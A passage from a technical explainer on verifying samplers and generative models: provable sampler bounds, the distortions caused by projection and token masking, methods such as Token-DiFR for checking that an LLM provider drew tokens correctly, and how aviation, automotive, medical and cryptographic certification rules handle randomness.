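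Giapitzakis and colleagues say this fits experiments in which image generators produced realistic pictures but got the proportions of classes wrong. They add that one of those studies attributes much of the effect to a difference between the training and testing prompts. Errors in these proportions would bias any failure rate estimated from the generator's scenes.

A better sampling program can't avoid this entirely. The same paper constructs pairs of noticeably different distributions for which a single learned score is accurate to within ε for both. Someone who has only that score cannot tell which of the two is the target. The difference between them grows with ε and, slowly, with how far apart the clusters are allowed to be.

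### What TorchLean proves about samplers

The convergence theorems above are proofs on paper about idealised programs. TorchLean's *Diffusion sampler theorems* are machine-checked in Lean, but they establish much less. Some are basic checks, such as that a sampler which takes no steps returns its starting noise unchanged. The main result concerns a deterministic sampler that moves in straight steps. If two inputs differ by some amount, one step of size dt can increase the difference by a factor of at most

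1 + |dt| × L

where L limits how quickly the direction computed from the network changes as its input changes. The theorem takes L as given, so another method has to establish it for the actual network.

This factor is never below 1. With L = 10 and a step size of 0.02, it is 1.2 per step, so over 50 steps an error could grow by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. A rounding error of 0.001 at the start could in principle become an error of about 9 in the output. Real samplers may behave far better, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

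Other theorems in the file cover steps that *contract*, meaning they bring any two inputs closer together. They show that such a step still contracts after TorchLean packages it in the general form its other tools use, but the contraction itself has to be proved separately. Repeated contraction then follows easily. If every step shrinks differences by at least 10%, 50 steps shrink them to at most about half a percent of their original size.

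Contraction protects against rounding errors, but it can't be the goal for a deterministic generator. With that much shrinkage, two starting values four units apart would end up 0.02 apart, and the generator would return nearly the same output every time. According to TorchLean's documentation, the file leaves out claims about whole distributions, such as whether the deterministic and noisy samplers produce the same probabilities, because these need further assumptions. Therefore, no theorem in the file shows that a sampler returns its outputs with the right frequencies.

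### Forcing every path to obey a rule

A team that can't prove that a generator obeys a rule can change the sampling program to enforce the rule. For paths, one method is projection, which replaces an invalid path with the nearest valid one. If projection is the last operation and the code is correct, every output path obeys the rule, however bad the network is. This is a stronger guarantee of validity than any of the probabilistic limits above.

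Projection also changes the probabilities. Suppose a generator's passing distances follow a bell curve with an average of three metres and a standard deviation of one metre, and the rule again requires at least two metres. About 16% of the paths would break the rule, and projection would move all of them to exactly two metres. Discarding each invalid path and drawing again would instead keep the valid paths in their original proportions.

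| Passing distance | No rule | Draw again | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 m | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 2.1 m | 2.5% | 3.0% | 18.4% |
| Above 4 m | 15.9% | 18.9% | 15.9% |

Projection puts 15.9% of all paths at exactly two metres. The total variation distance between the two methods is also 15.9%. If the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position is wrong by ten centimetres, up to 18.4% of the projected paths could come too close, compared with 3.0% of the redrawn ones. Projecting to a larger distance than the rule requires can reduce this danger, but the paths will still concentrate at the new limit.

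With a diffusion sampler, a team may project after every step to steer the path towards the valid set early. This can also distort the output, because a valid path with noise added often looks invalid. A path at three metres, with noise of standard deviation 2, appears below two metres 31% of the time. Projecting it then alters a run that might have ended validly on its own. It also gives the network inputs with a different distribution from the noisy data it was trained on. The convergence theorems don't apply to such a sampler as they stand, because they compare ordinary steps with ideal ones and have no term for the projection.

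### Forcing text into a permitted format

Developers often want a language model to produce only text in a fixed format, so that another program can read it. The usual method, masking, sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero before each draw and rescales the rest. Every finished text is valid, but the probabilities can be badly wrong.

Suppose a clinical program must return either "refer urgently" or "discharge". The model's first word is "refer" with probability 60% and "discharge" with probability 40%. After "refer", it gives "routinely" a probability of 95% and "urgently" 5%, but the format doesn't allow "routinely". The model's own probability for "refer urgently" is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%, compared with 40% for "discharge". To keep those proportions, the program should return "refer urgently" 7% of the time (3/43). Masking blocks disallowed words only as they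 come up, so the program still chooses "refer" 60% of the time and then has to continue with "urgently", which makes it return "refer urgently" more than eight times as often as it should.

The 7% answer isn't necessarily the best medical answer either. The model gave most of its probability to a routine referral, which neither permitted answer expresses. The fault here is in the format, and a check for valid outputs alone would never reveal it.

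Unlike an image generator, this program has a target that a tester can calculate, since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. A test in the style of Barbarik2 could restrict the program to two texts and count how often it returns each. But a program that applies the restriction by masking isn't subquery consistent, so it can fail the test even when its unrestricted draws are perfect. In the example, it would return one of the texts 60% of the time instead of 7%.

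Drawing whole texts until one is valid gives the right proportions. In the example this takes 2.3 attempts on average, but like Zar's retries, it becomes impractical when valid results are very rare. A team that only needs an estimate, such as a failure rate, can keep the masked draws and reweight them, as with the deliberately skewed traffic scenes. Each text's weight is the product of the shares of probability that the mask left at each step. "Refer urgently" gets a weight of 0.05 and "discharge" a weight of 1, which restores the ratio of 3 to 40. Reweighting doesn't help a clinic that needs a single answer for one patient.

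## How can the token choices of a deployed language model be checked?

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token before it draws one, so a trusted second copy can recompute those probabilities and check the choice. Rerunning the prompt with the same seed often produces a different text even when both copies work correctly, because tiny rounding differences can change a token. Engineers can either eliminate those differences or judge whether a mismatch is small enough to come from rounding.

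### Why the same prompt gives different text

Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total stays at 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum rounds to 101.

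The order in which a real server adds numbers depends on how many other people are using it. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the GPU divides the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two processors share the numbers of a request that runs alone, but a single processor adds them all in order when the request is in a batch of four.

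The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, where the program makes no random draw. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different outputs. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a preprint covering 4,104 experiments, reports that models served by five companies reproduced their own outputs only 22.1% of the time at temperature zero with fixed seeds, compared with 95.6% for models running locally.

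Most rounding differences don't change which token is chosen, because one token usually scores well above the rest. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change the choice, and every later token is then generated from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512-token answers with and without batching. Hundreds of tokens usually matched, but after the first mismatch most pairs of answers diverged almost at once. Comparing the texts therefore can't distinguish a harmless rounding difference from a fault.

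### Making replay exact

A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. A *batch-invariant* kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published a set of these kernels in September 2025, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with them gave identical outputs.

The fixed order slows the server because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch size. In one test by Gond and colleagues, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a reproducible answer, but the server's output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. CoRun avoids most of this slowdown by processing each prompt alone and then padding every batch to the same size with dummy entries. In the *DeepSeek-V4* report (2026), the developer claims that its own batch-invariant kernels hardly slow the system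 at all.

Each request also has to keep its own random numbers. A request can move to a different position in the batch while the server is generating its answer, so CoRun attaches the state of the random number generator to the request rather than the position.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) tested exact replay with 1,000 prompts on two machines that had the same type of GPU, the H100. For each run they computed a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes, from the prompt, the network's scores and the tokens. All the hashes matched over 10,000 runs, but none matched between an H100 and an older A100. The scores on the two types of GPU differed by only about one part in ten million, so the texts may often have been the same. These results are the team's report on its own product, EigenAI.

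The team also traced some mismatches to faulty memory, so exact replay can expose hardware faults. It is less useful for finding software bugs, because a verifier that has to run the same software on the same type of chip will often reproduce the same wrong text, and the hashes will match. Finding these bugs requires a different implementation, which will usually round differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences.

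### Gumbel-max sampling

Karvonen and colleagues developed such a comparison, Token-DiFR. It relies on Gumbel-max sampling, the method most modern serving programs use to draw tokens.

The network gives each token a score, and the token's probability should be proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. The traffic sampler described earlier lays probabilities along a line and picks a point. Gumbel-max sampling instead adds random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise is −T × ln(−ln U), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each token, this method picks each token with exactly the intended probability.

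Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1. The sampler should choose the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%. If the seed produces U values of about 0.40 and 0.76, the noise values are 0.1 and 1.3.

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Second | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The second token has the higher score, 2.3 against 2.1, so it is the only correct choice with this seed. Another seed would probably have selected the first token. If the provider returned the first token here, its score was 0.2 too low.

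### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

The check has five steps:

1. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into its own trusted copy of the model, the reference implementation. This computes the scores for every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token that should have won.
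4. It records the gap between that token's total and the total of the provider's token. The gap is zero if they are the same token. If the reference's top-p filter, or a similar one, would have discarded the provider's token, the verifier records a fixed maximum.
5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be correct.

In step 2 the verifier uses the provider's own text, so one mismatch doesn't make all the later tokens look wrong. Processing a finished text is also typically three to five times faster than generating it.

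The size of a gap helps distinguish rounding from faults. In correct runs of the model Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.9% of the gaps were 0.15 or less, so a gap of 0.2 would be unusual, though not proof of a fault. A serious sampling error produces much larger gaps. If a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug dropped a token whose probability was 70% and the program returned one whose probability was 20%, the gap at temperature zero would be ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25.

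The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Anthropic's outputs came from a separate misconfiguration that made the probabilities wrong, although Karvonen and colleagues describe the two faults as one bug. A correct reference would normally have filtered out such characters, so they would have received the maximum gap. These are predictions based on how the method works, since the published experiments used deliberately introduced faults.

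### What the experiments found

Karvonen and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts with three models. The correct runs used different GPUs, different numbers of GPUs and two serving programs. Each faulty run changed one setting. Some used quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits.

The results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation of the network with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. That figure includes thresholds that would produce many false alarms. The table gives a stricter version on the same scale, which counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%.

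| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit network | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The temperature error was undetectable in this comparison because the correct runs came from a mixture of hardware. Correct runs on an A100 had an average gap of 0.02, while runs with the wrong temperature averaged 0.00 to two decimal places. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this error.

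The verifier also has to decide how large a difference to accept as rounding, just as a sampler test requires choosing a tolerance ε. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced gaps about as large as those from 8-bit storage when run on one of the two serving programs, even though that program was following the same specification. The team left those runs out of its main set of correct runs. Including them would have made the test more tolerant and 8-bit storage hard to detect.

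### Wrong seeds and random bugs

Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match when the provider follows the specification. Their detailed results range from 95% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the hardware. But even with the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of tokens matched, because the models often gave one token such a high probability that the sampling noise made no difference. A high match rate is therefore weak evidence by itself that the provider followed the specification, and the size of the mismatches matters more. The average gap was between 0.27 and 0.51 with the wrong seed, and at most 0.06 in correct runs.

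The team also simulated a sampler bug. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the scores and chose at random from the most probable tokens, either the top 2 or the top 32. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the top-2 version because the other 99% of tokens were normal. A calculation that used only the largest 0.01% or so of gaps separated the faulty batches perfectly from the correct ones with 10,000 tokens.

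That calculation works well for rare, large errors, but an engineer looking for an unknown bug doesn't know which kind of error to expect. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several calculations in parallel. Each extra calculation adds a chance of false alarms, so the thresholds have to account for this.

A verdict based on thousands of tokens is weak evidence about one short answer. With only ten tokens, the stricter AUC for 4-bit quantisation was 0.547, barely better than guessing. Raising an alarm whenever the reference would have filtered out a token doesn't solve this, because it would flag many correct answers. In correct A100 runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reference would have filtered out about one token in 900. If these events were independent, roughly 42% of correct 500-token answers would trigger an alarm.

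Regular spot checks suit Token-DiFR better. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 299 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer. Whether the test then detects the fault depends on how large the gaps are.

### Tests that don't need a seed

Many providers don't let customers set a seed. Two statistical tests, both of which Karvonen and colleagues describe, use only the provider's ordinary answers.

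*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model. It compares pairs of answers position by position and counts how many characters or tokens agree. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources should be as similar, on average, as answers from the same source. The test reports a difference if answers from different sources are less similar than chance would explain.

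For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then orders the answers by score. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Too many provider answers near one end, across prompts, indicate a fault.

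Fully comparing two unknown distributions over long texts would take an impossible number of samples. These tests are practical because they examine one feature, such as similarity or rank, but they can miss a fault that hardly affects that feature. Karvonen and colleagues note that the rank-based test did not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation, whereas Token-DiFR detected it within a few thousand tokens.

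An even simpler measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the trusted model assigns to each token the provider returned. It needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantisation. But it did detect the small temperature error on mixed hardware, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common.

Two errors can also cancel out in the average cross-entropy. Quantisation to 4 bits raised the average, and a lower temperature reduces it. When the team combined the two so that the average matched a correct run's, cross-entropy did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the fault.

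### Fingerprints of the network's internal values

A matching token gives Token-DiFR little information, but the network's internal values, called activations, can reveal a difference even when the tokens match. In Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, the provider saves a compressed record of these values as it generates the text. To make the record, it multiplies a list of several thousand activations by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, sometimes only two numbers long. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists.

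This method detected 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. It also sent 25 to 75% less data than an earlier fingerprinting method, TOPLOC, at the same accuracy.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that fingerprints can show that the correct network processed the text, but not that the sampler chose the tokens correctly. If a faulty sampler dropped the most probable token, the network would still process the resulting text correctly and the fingerprints would match. In the experiments, the stricter AUC for a wrong seed stayed at about 0.51, close to guessing. The team therefore recommends using both methods when a system needs the highest confidence.

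### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that someone carried out a computation correctly. Others can check it without repeating the computation or seeing the model's internal numbers. This would suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret, but producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model.

Karvonen and colleagues consider these proofs impractical. They cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, and another, zkLLM, that takes 803 seconds for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days.

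That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM's roughly 15-minute proof covers an input of 2,048 tokens. Once an answer exists, a prover could process all of it together, as Token-DiFR's verifier does. At 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, the proof takes about 0.4 seconds per token.

Newer systems are faster. The figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to about 0.02 seconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. But Sable ran on a faster GPU than zkLLM, and it doesn't yet keep the network secret. Proofs on ordinary processors are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards.

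A proof covers only the computation that it describes. According to *Sable*, zkLLM replaces some of the network's functions with approximations, so its proof covers a slightly different calculation. A proof that the network's scores are correct also doesn't show that the sampler drew the right token. To show that, the proof would have to include the seed and the sampling code.

### What each method needs from the provider

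| Method | What the provider supplies | What the verifier needs | Does it check the random draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Seed, reproducible kernels and full details of software and hardware | The model and a matching machine | Yes, for the given seed |
| Token-DiFR | Seed and sampling procedure | The model | Yes, for the given seed |
| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary answers | Answers from a trusted copy | Only through its effect on many answers |
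| Rank-based uniformity test | Ordinary answers | The model | Only through its effect on many answers |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed activations | The model | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof of each computation | A program to check the proof | Only if the proof includes it |

Most of these methods require the model itself, so a hospital that buys access to a closed model can't use them on its own. The developer can still use them to check its own servers. If the hospital could get trusted answers from the developer, it could use Model Equality Testing.

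With an openly available model, customers can run Token-DiFR at temperature zero without knowing a seed. This checks the network's scores and whether the program picks the highest one, but not the code that generates and adds the noise. The difference between temperature zero and other settings can matter, since Anthropic's December 2024 workaround applied only at temperature zero.

Checking some serving methods requires more records. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues explain that, for one common version, the provider would have to record how it chose each token. They tested neither this nor programs that force text into a permitted format.

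### What agreement with a reference leaves open

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-zero checks on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two services had scores consistent with their advertised settings. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. The team warns that a high score shows that a service is following a different specification, which doesn't necessarily make its answers worse.

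A low score has a similar limitation, because the provider and the verifier may share a fault. Suppose a broken hardware generator gives thousands of requests the same seed. Each answer would match the reference perfectly, but the answers would not be independent draws. Answers could also match if both programs used a noise generator with the wrong spread. Finding these faults requires separate tests of the seeds and the noise, or a proof about the code that produces them.

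The specification itself may also be unsafe. In the clinical program described earlier, masking made "refer urgently" far too common. If the reference applied the same masking, every token could match and the average gap would be zero, but the program would still refer too many patients urgently.

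## What do certification rules ask of a component that draws at random?

Comparing a program with a reference copy can show that it follows its specification, but certification also requires someone outside the company to agree that the specification is adequate. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. For a sampler, those requirements would have to cover how often each output occurs. Established software standards rely on tests with one correct answer, and the newer rules for machine learning focus on the trained network.

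### How aviation certifies conventional software

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. Developers first work out the worst effect a software error could have, which determines how thoroughly they must test. The last column of the table comes from the separate rules for large passenger aircraft, which limit how often a whole system may fail.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise | Limit on system failures with that effect |
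|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself | One in a billion flight hours |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Both outcomes of every decision | One in 10 million |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement | One in 100,000 |

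Levels D and E, for software whose failure would have minor or no effects, require no such coverage. At the other levels, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests with a known correct result. They also trace the code back to the requirements, so that every part of the program has a reason to be there. The level A measure is called MC/DC. For the rule that excludes traffic scenes with both night and low sun, it requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only night true, and one with only low sun true.

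These methods work well on the deterministic part of a sampler. A developer who fed the faulty traffic sampler 0.73 and expected the fourth scene would have found the error at once. But if the code were right and the random number generator never produced anything above 0.70, tests with hand-picked numbers would exercise every line and pass, even though three of the six scenes would never appear in use.

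DO-178C also accepts mathematical proof. According to Urban and Miné, testing and reviews account for more than half the cost of developing avionics software, and this 2010s revision, with its supplement DO-333, allowed formal methods to replace some of that work. The proof method must be sound, meaning that every property it proves is true. A result about source code counts for the running program only if the compilation step is certified too. Urban and Miné describe avionics developers using CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the program's meaning. Neither of SampCert's routes to running code has a proof of that kind, so its theorems alone would not satisfy this rule.

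### Failure rates for hardware, process for software

The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that tenth equally among them. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

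DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level. A worn part fails at unpredictable times, so engineers can give it a failure rate. A programming error is a design mistake that produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, and developers are supposed to find and remove it.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes the same division between hardware and software. Engineers rate each hazard from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control. At ASIL D, the target rate for random hardware failures that would violate the safety goal is below one per 100 million hours. The standard sets no such target for software and instead has developers follow a prescribed process, for which it highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D.

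A random draw fits neither category well. A generator that produces a hazardous output once in a billion draws may have no worn part and no programming error, because the rate is part of its design. In principle, engineers could include that rate in the system's failure calculation, as they do for hardware, but they would first need evidence for it, and neither standard provides a method for getting that evidence from software.

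Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. SUMO's accident-free traffic was a comparable problem in a test tool, because it gave a misleading crash rate even though the tool worked as designed. Tambon and colleagues reviewed an early edition of the standard and found no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or uncertainty. They also concluded in 2021 that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes DO-178 as insufficient for such systems, because their behaviour comes from data rather than written requirements.

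### EASA's guidance for aviation

The most detailed public guidance for machine learning in aviation comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, is not binding, but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects. The paper covers supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in depth, begins to cover unsupervised learning, and leaves generative models for later.

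The paper introduces *learning assurance*, which extends the checks on code to the data and the training process. EASA initially accepts supervised learning only in components without level A or B items, and unsupervised learning only at level D. EASA says it set these limits because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives don't exist yet.

Several objectives deal with randomness:

- Developers should show that they can reproduce the training process.
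- They should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and random starting values are one possible cause of instability.
- They should expect further guidance on graphics processors, whose operations may run in an order that varies between runs.

Developers have to repeat the performance tests on the deployed model and check that conversion hasn't changed its properties beyond agreed tolerances. They also assess differences in hardware and mathematical libraries, unless they verify the model completely on the final hardware. Checks like these might have exposed the number-format mismatch in Anthropic's servers. But the objectives for verifying the deployed model cover performance, stability, robustness and stated requirements, and none directly covers how often each output occurs. If a team wrote the target distribution into its requirements, it would have to test the frequencies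 under EASA's objective on requirements-based testing. The team and the regulator would choose the test, tolerance and error probability.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with people at a distance or absent. A personal blog post on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that large language models are now in scope. Developers could use off-the-shelf models, but only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation. Those chapters set out the framework without the technical detail, so the post doesn't show what EASA would want to know about how a model draws tokens.

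Binding rules are further away. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as technology-independent. Such requirements can apply to a sampler without mentioning it, but they give its developer little help in choosing a test.

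EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, argues that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the paper argues that the tool should be qualified to match the risk. Suppose a team uses an AI-based generator to estimate a failure rate and checks only that each scene is legal. The estimate also depends on how often the generator produces each kind of scene, which nobody has verified, so on this principle the generator would need qualification.

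The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a more detailed joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324). EASA's 2024 paper lists their work among the sources the agency expects to use for acceptable methods. The drafting group limited the first issue to supervised models that finish learning before installation. That scope suits a frozen image classifier much better than a generator, and it leaves random draws outside the group's main concern.

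### Rules for vehicles, medical devices and high-risk AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the road-vehicle standards to AI. It calls for a structured safety argument that links requirements, data, test results and monitoring on the road. The document's published scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention random draws or generative models. The document concentrates on general principles of machine learning rather than particular methods. A manufacturer could include a Barbarik2 verdict or a proof about a sampler in the safety argument, but would have to justify its relevance without citing the scope statement.

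The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The draft recommends testing on data kept separate from the training data, reporting results with confidence intervals and by relevant patient group, and planning how to monitor performance after release. The FDA specifically asked for comments on whether these recommendations were adequate for generative AI. The draft gives no separate method for checking a sampler.

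The usual accuracy study runs a device once per scan, so it can't show whether a device that draws at random misses the same patients every time. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95% of 1,000 diseased scans in such a study. It may miss the same 50 patients on every run, or it may miss each patient in about one run out of 20. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but repeating the run would help only in the second case. Running each scan 20 times would distinguish the two, and the manufacturer could report the variation for each patient along with the average.

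The EU's AI Act comes closest to using probabilistic terms. Its duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit a high-risk system's purpose, then test the system against them. A limit α on the probability of a bad output, as Dvijotham and colleagues propose, would fit this description. The Act gives no values for the thresholds and no procedure for testing a sampler. It regulates generative AI elsewhere, for example through a duty to mark synthetic content, but the high-risk duties don't mention generative models or sampling.

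In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through the rules EASA is drafting.

### How cryptography certifies random numbers

Cryptography has had certified random generators for years, because encryption keys must be unpredictable. Governments and banks buy hardware that independent laboratories have evaluated. In the United States the laboratories apply NIST's SP 800-90B, and in Germany they apply AIS 31, from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

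NIST's document measures a source by its *min-entropy*, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy per flip. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has 0.86 bits, so a key as strong as 256 fair flips needs at least 297 flips of the biased coin.

For a source whose outputs may depend on each other, the evaluation works roughly as follows:

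1. The developer describes the physical noise source, explains why it is unpredictable and estimates its min-entropy.
2. The laboratory takes a million consecutive raw outputs, before any processing that could hide a weakness.
3. It applies ten statistical estimators to the data and keeps the lowest result.
4. It restarts the device 1,000 times and records 1,000 outputs after each restart.
5. The certified figure can't exceed the developer's own estimate, even if the statistical results are higher.

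The restarts test whether a device begins from a similar state each time. A single long recording would miss this fault, which is similar to the one mentioned earlier, where thousands of requests receive the same seed.

The developer's explanation is necessary because no test of the outputs can prove unpredictability. A program could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a fixed secret key. Its output would pass the statistical tests, as Dahiya and colleagues' altered numbers passed NIST's randomness tests, but anyone with the key could predict all of it.

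AIS 31 goes further by requiring developers of its main classes of physical generator to supply a *stochastic model*, which is a family of distributions that contains the true one throughout the device's life. A simple model might be that the bits are independent and the probability of a 1 stays between 45% and 55% as the chip warms up and ages. The evaluator can check the model against the physics and against measurements, then calculate the worst-case min-entropy, which is again 0.86 bits. This makes statistical testing much easier, because the tests only have to check a model with one unknown number.

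Both schemes also require tests during operation, since a generator that was sound in the laboratory can fail later. NIST specifies two simple ones. The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same output occurs too many times in a row. For a source with one bit of min-entropy per output and a false alarm probability of about one in a million, the limit is 21. The adaptive proportion test raises an alarm if the value of the first bit in a block of 1,024 bits occurs 589 or more times in that block.

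These tests monitor the noise source but not everything after it, so they can miss faults in later stages. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms of AMD's faulty RDSEED instruction returned zero too often, but the 64-bit form worked correctly, so the noise source was probably sound and a health test on it would not have detected the fault.

### What carries over to other samplers

A sampler with a complicated target distribution also needs sound random numbers, so developers can use a certified source to support one of the assumptions in a proof such as SampCert's. Laboratory tests, checks during operation and an explanation of why the program should produce the right distribution each cover faults that the others miss, as they do for random sources.

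The checks during operation need some adaptation because, with 2⁷⁰ possible scenes, even a badly biased generator may never repeat one, so counting repetitions is little help. A developer can count broad categories instead. If low sun and a pedestrian should occur together in 5% of scenes, a block of 1,024 should contain about 51 such scenes. With a correct sampler, fewer than one block in a million would contain under 20, so an alarm at that level would rarely be false. This works only for categories listed in advance.

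The biggest obstacle to borrowing from cryptography is that cryptographers can repair a weak source without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, but no comparable method can restore a dangerous scene to a frequency of 5% when nobody knows its current frequency. If a coin's flips are independent but biased, a program can read them in pairs, return the first flip when the two differ, and discard the pair when they match. The result is fair because heads-tails and tails-heads are equally likely whatever the bias. This repair is possible because the target, equal odds, is so simple.

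Most neural generators also cannot be described by a short physical model. A noise source may have one or two unknown quantities that an evaluator can measure, but an image generator has millions or billions of parameters, and its target distribution has no formula. For a standard sampler such as the geometric one, the distribution can be derived in a few lines of mathematics, so an evaluation in the style of AIS 31 looks realistic.

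### Three billion trials without a failure

Without a proof or a model, a developer could try to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing alone. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

For a failure probability of one in a billion, this gives the three billion trials mentioned earlier. A single failure during testing raises the required total to about 4.7 billion.

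If each trial is an hour of operation, three billion trials take about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 34 years, and a significant change to the software could invalidate the earlier hours. Simulation is faster, but the result then depends on another sampler.

Draws can be much faster to collect than flight hours. A noise routine that takes a microsecond per draw finishes three billion in 50 minutes, while an image generator that takes a second per draw needs 95 years for the same number. But the legal limit applies per hour. If a car's planner draws ten paths a second and any of them could cause a catastrophe, a limit of one in a billion per hour allows a failure probability of only about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per draw. Demonstrating that takes about 10¹⁴ draws, or more than three years even at a microsecond each.

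### Can the architecture meet the target instead?

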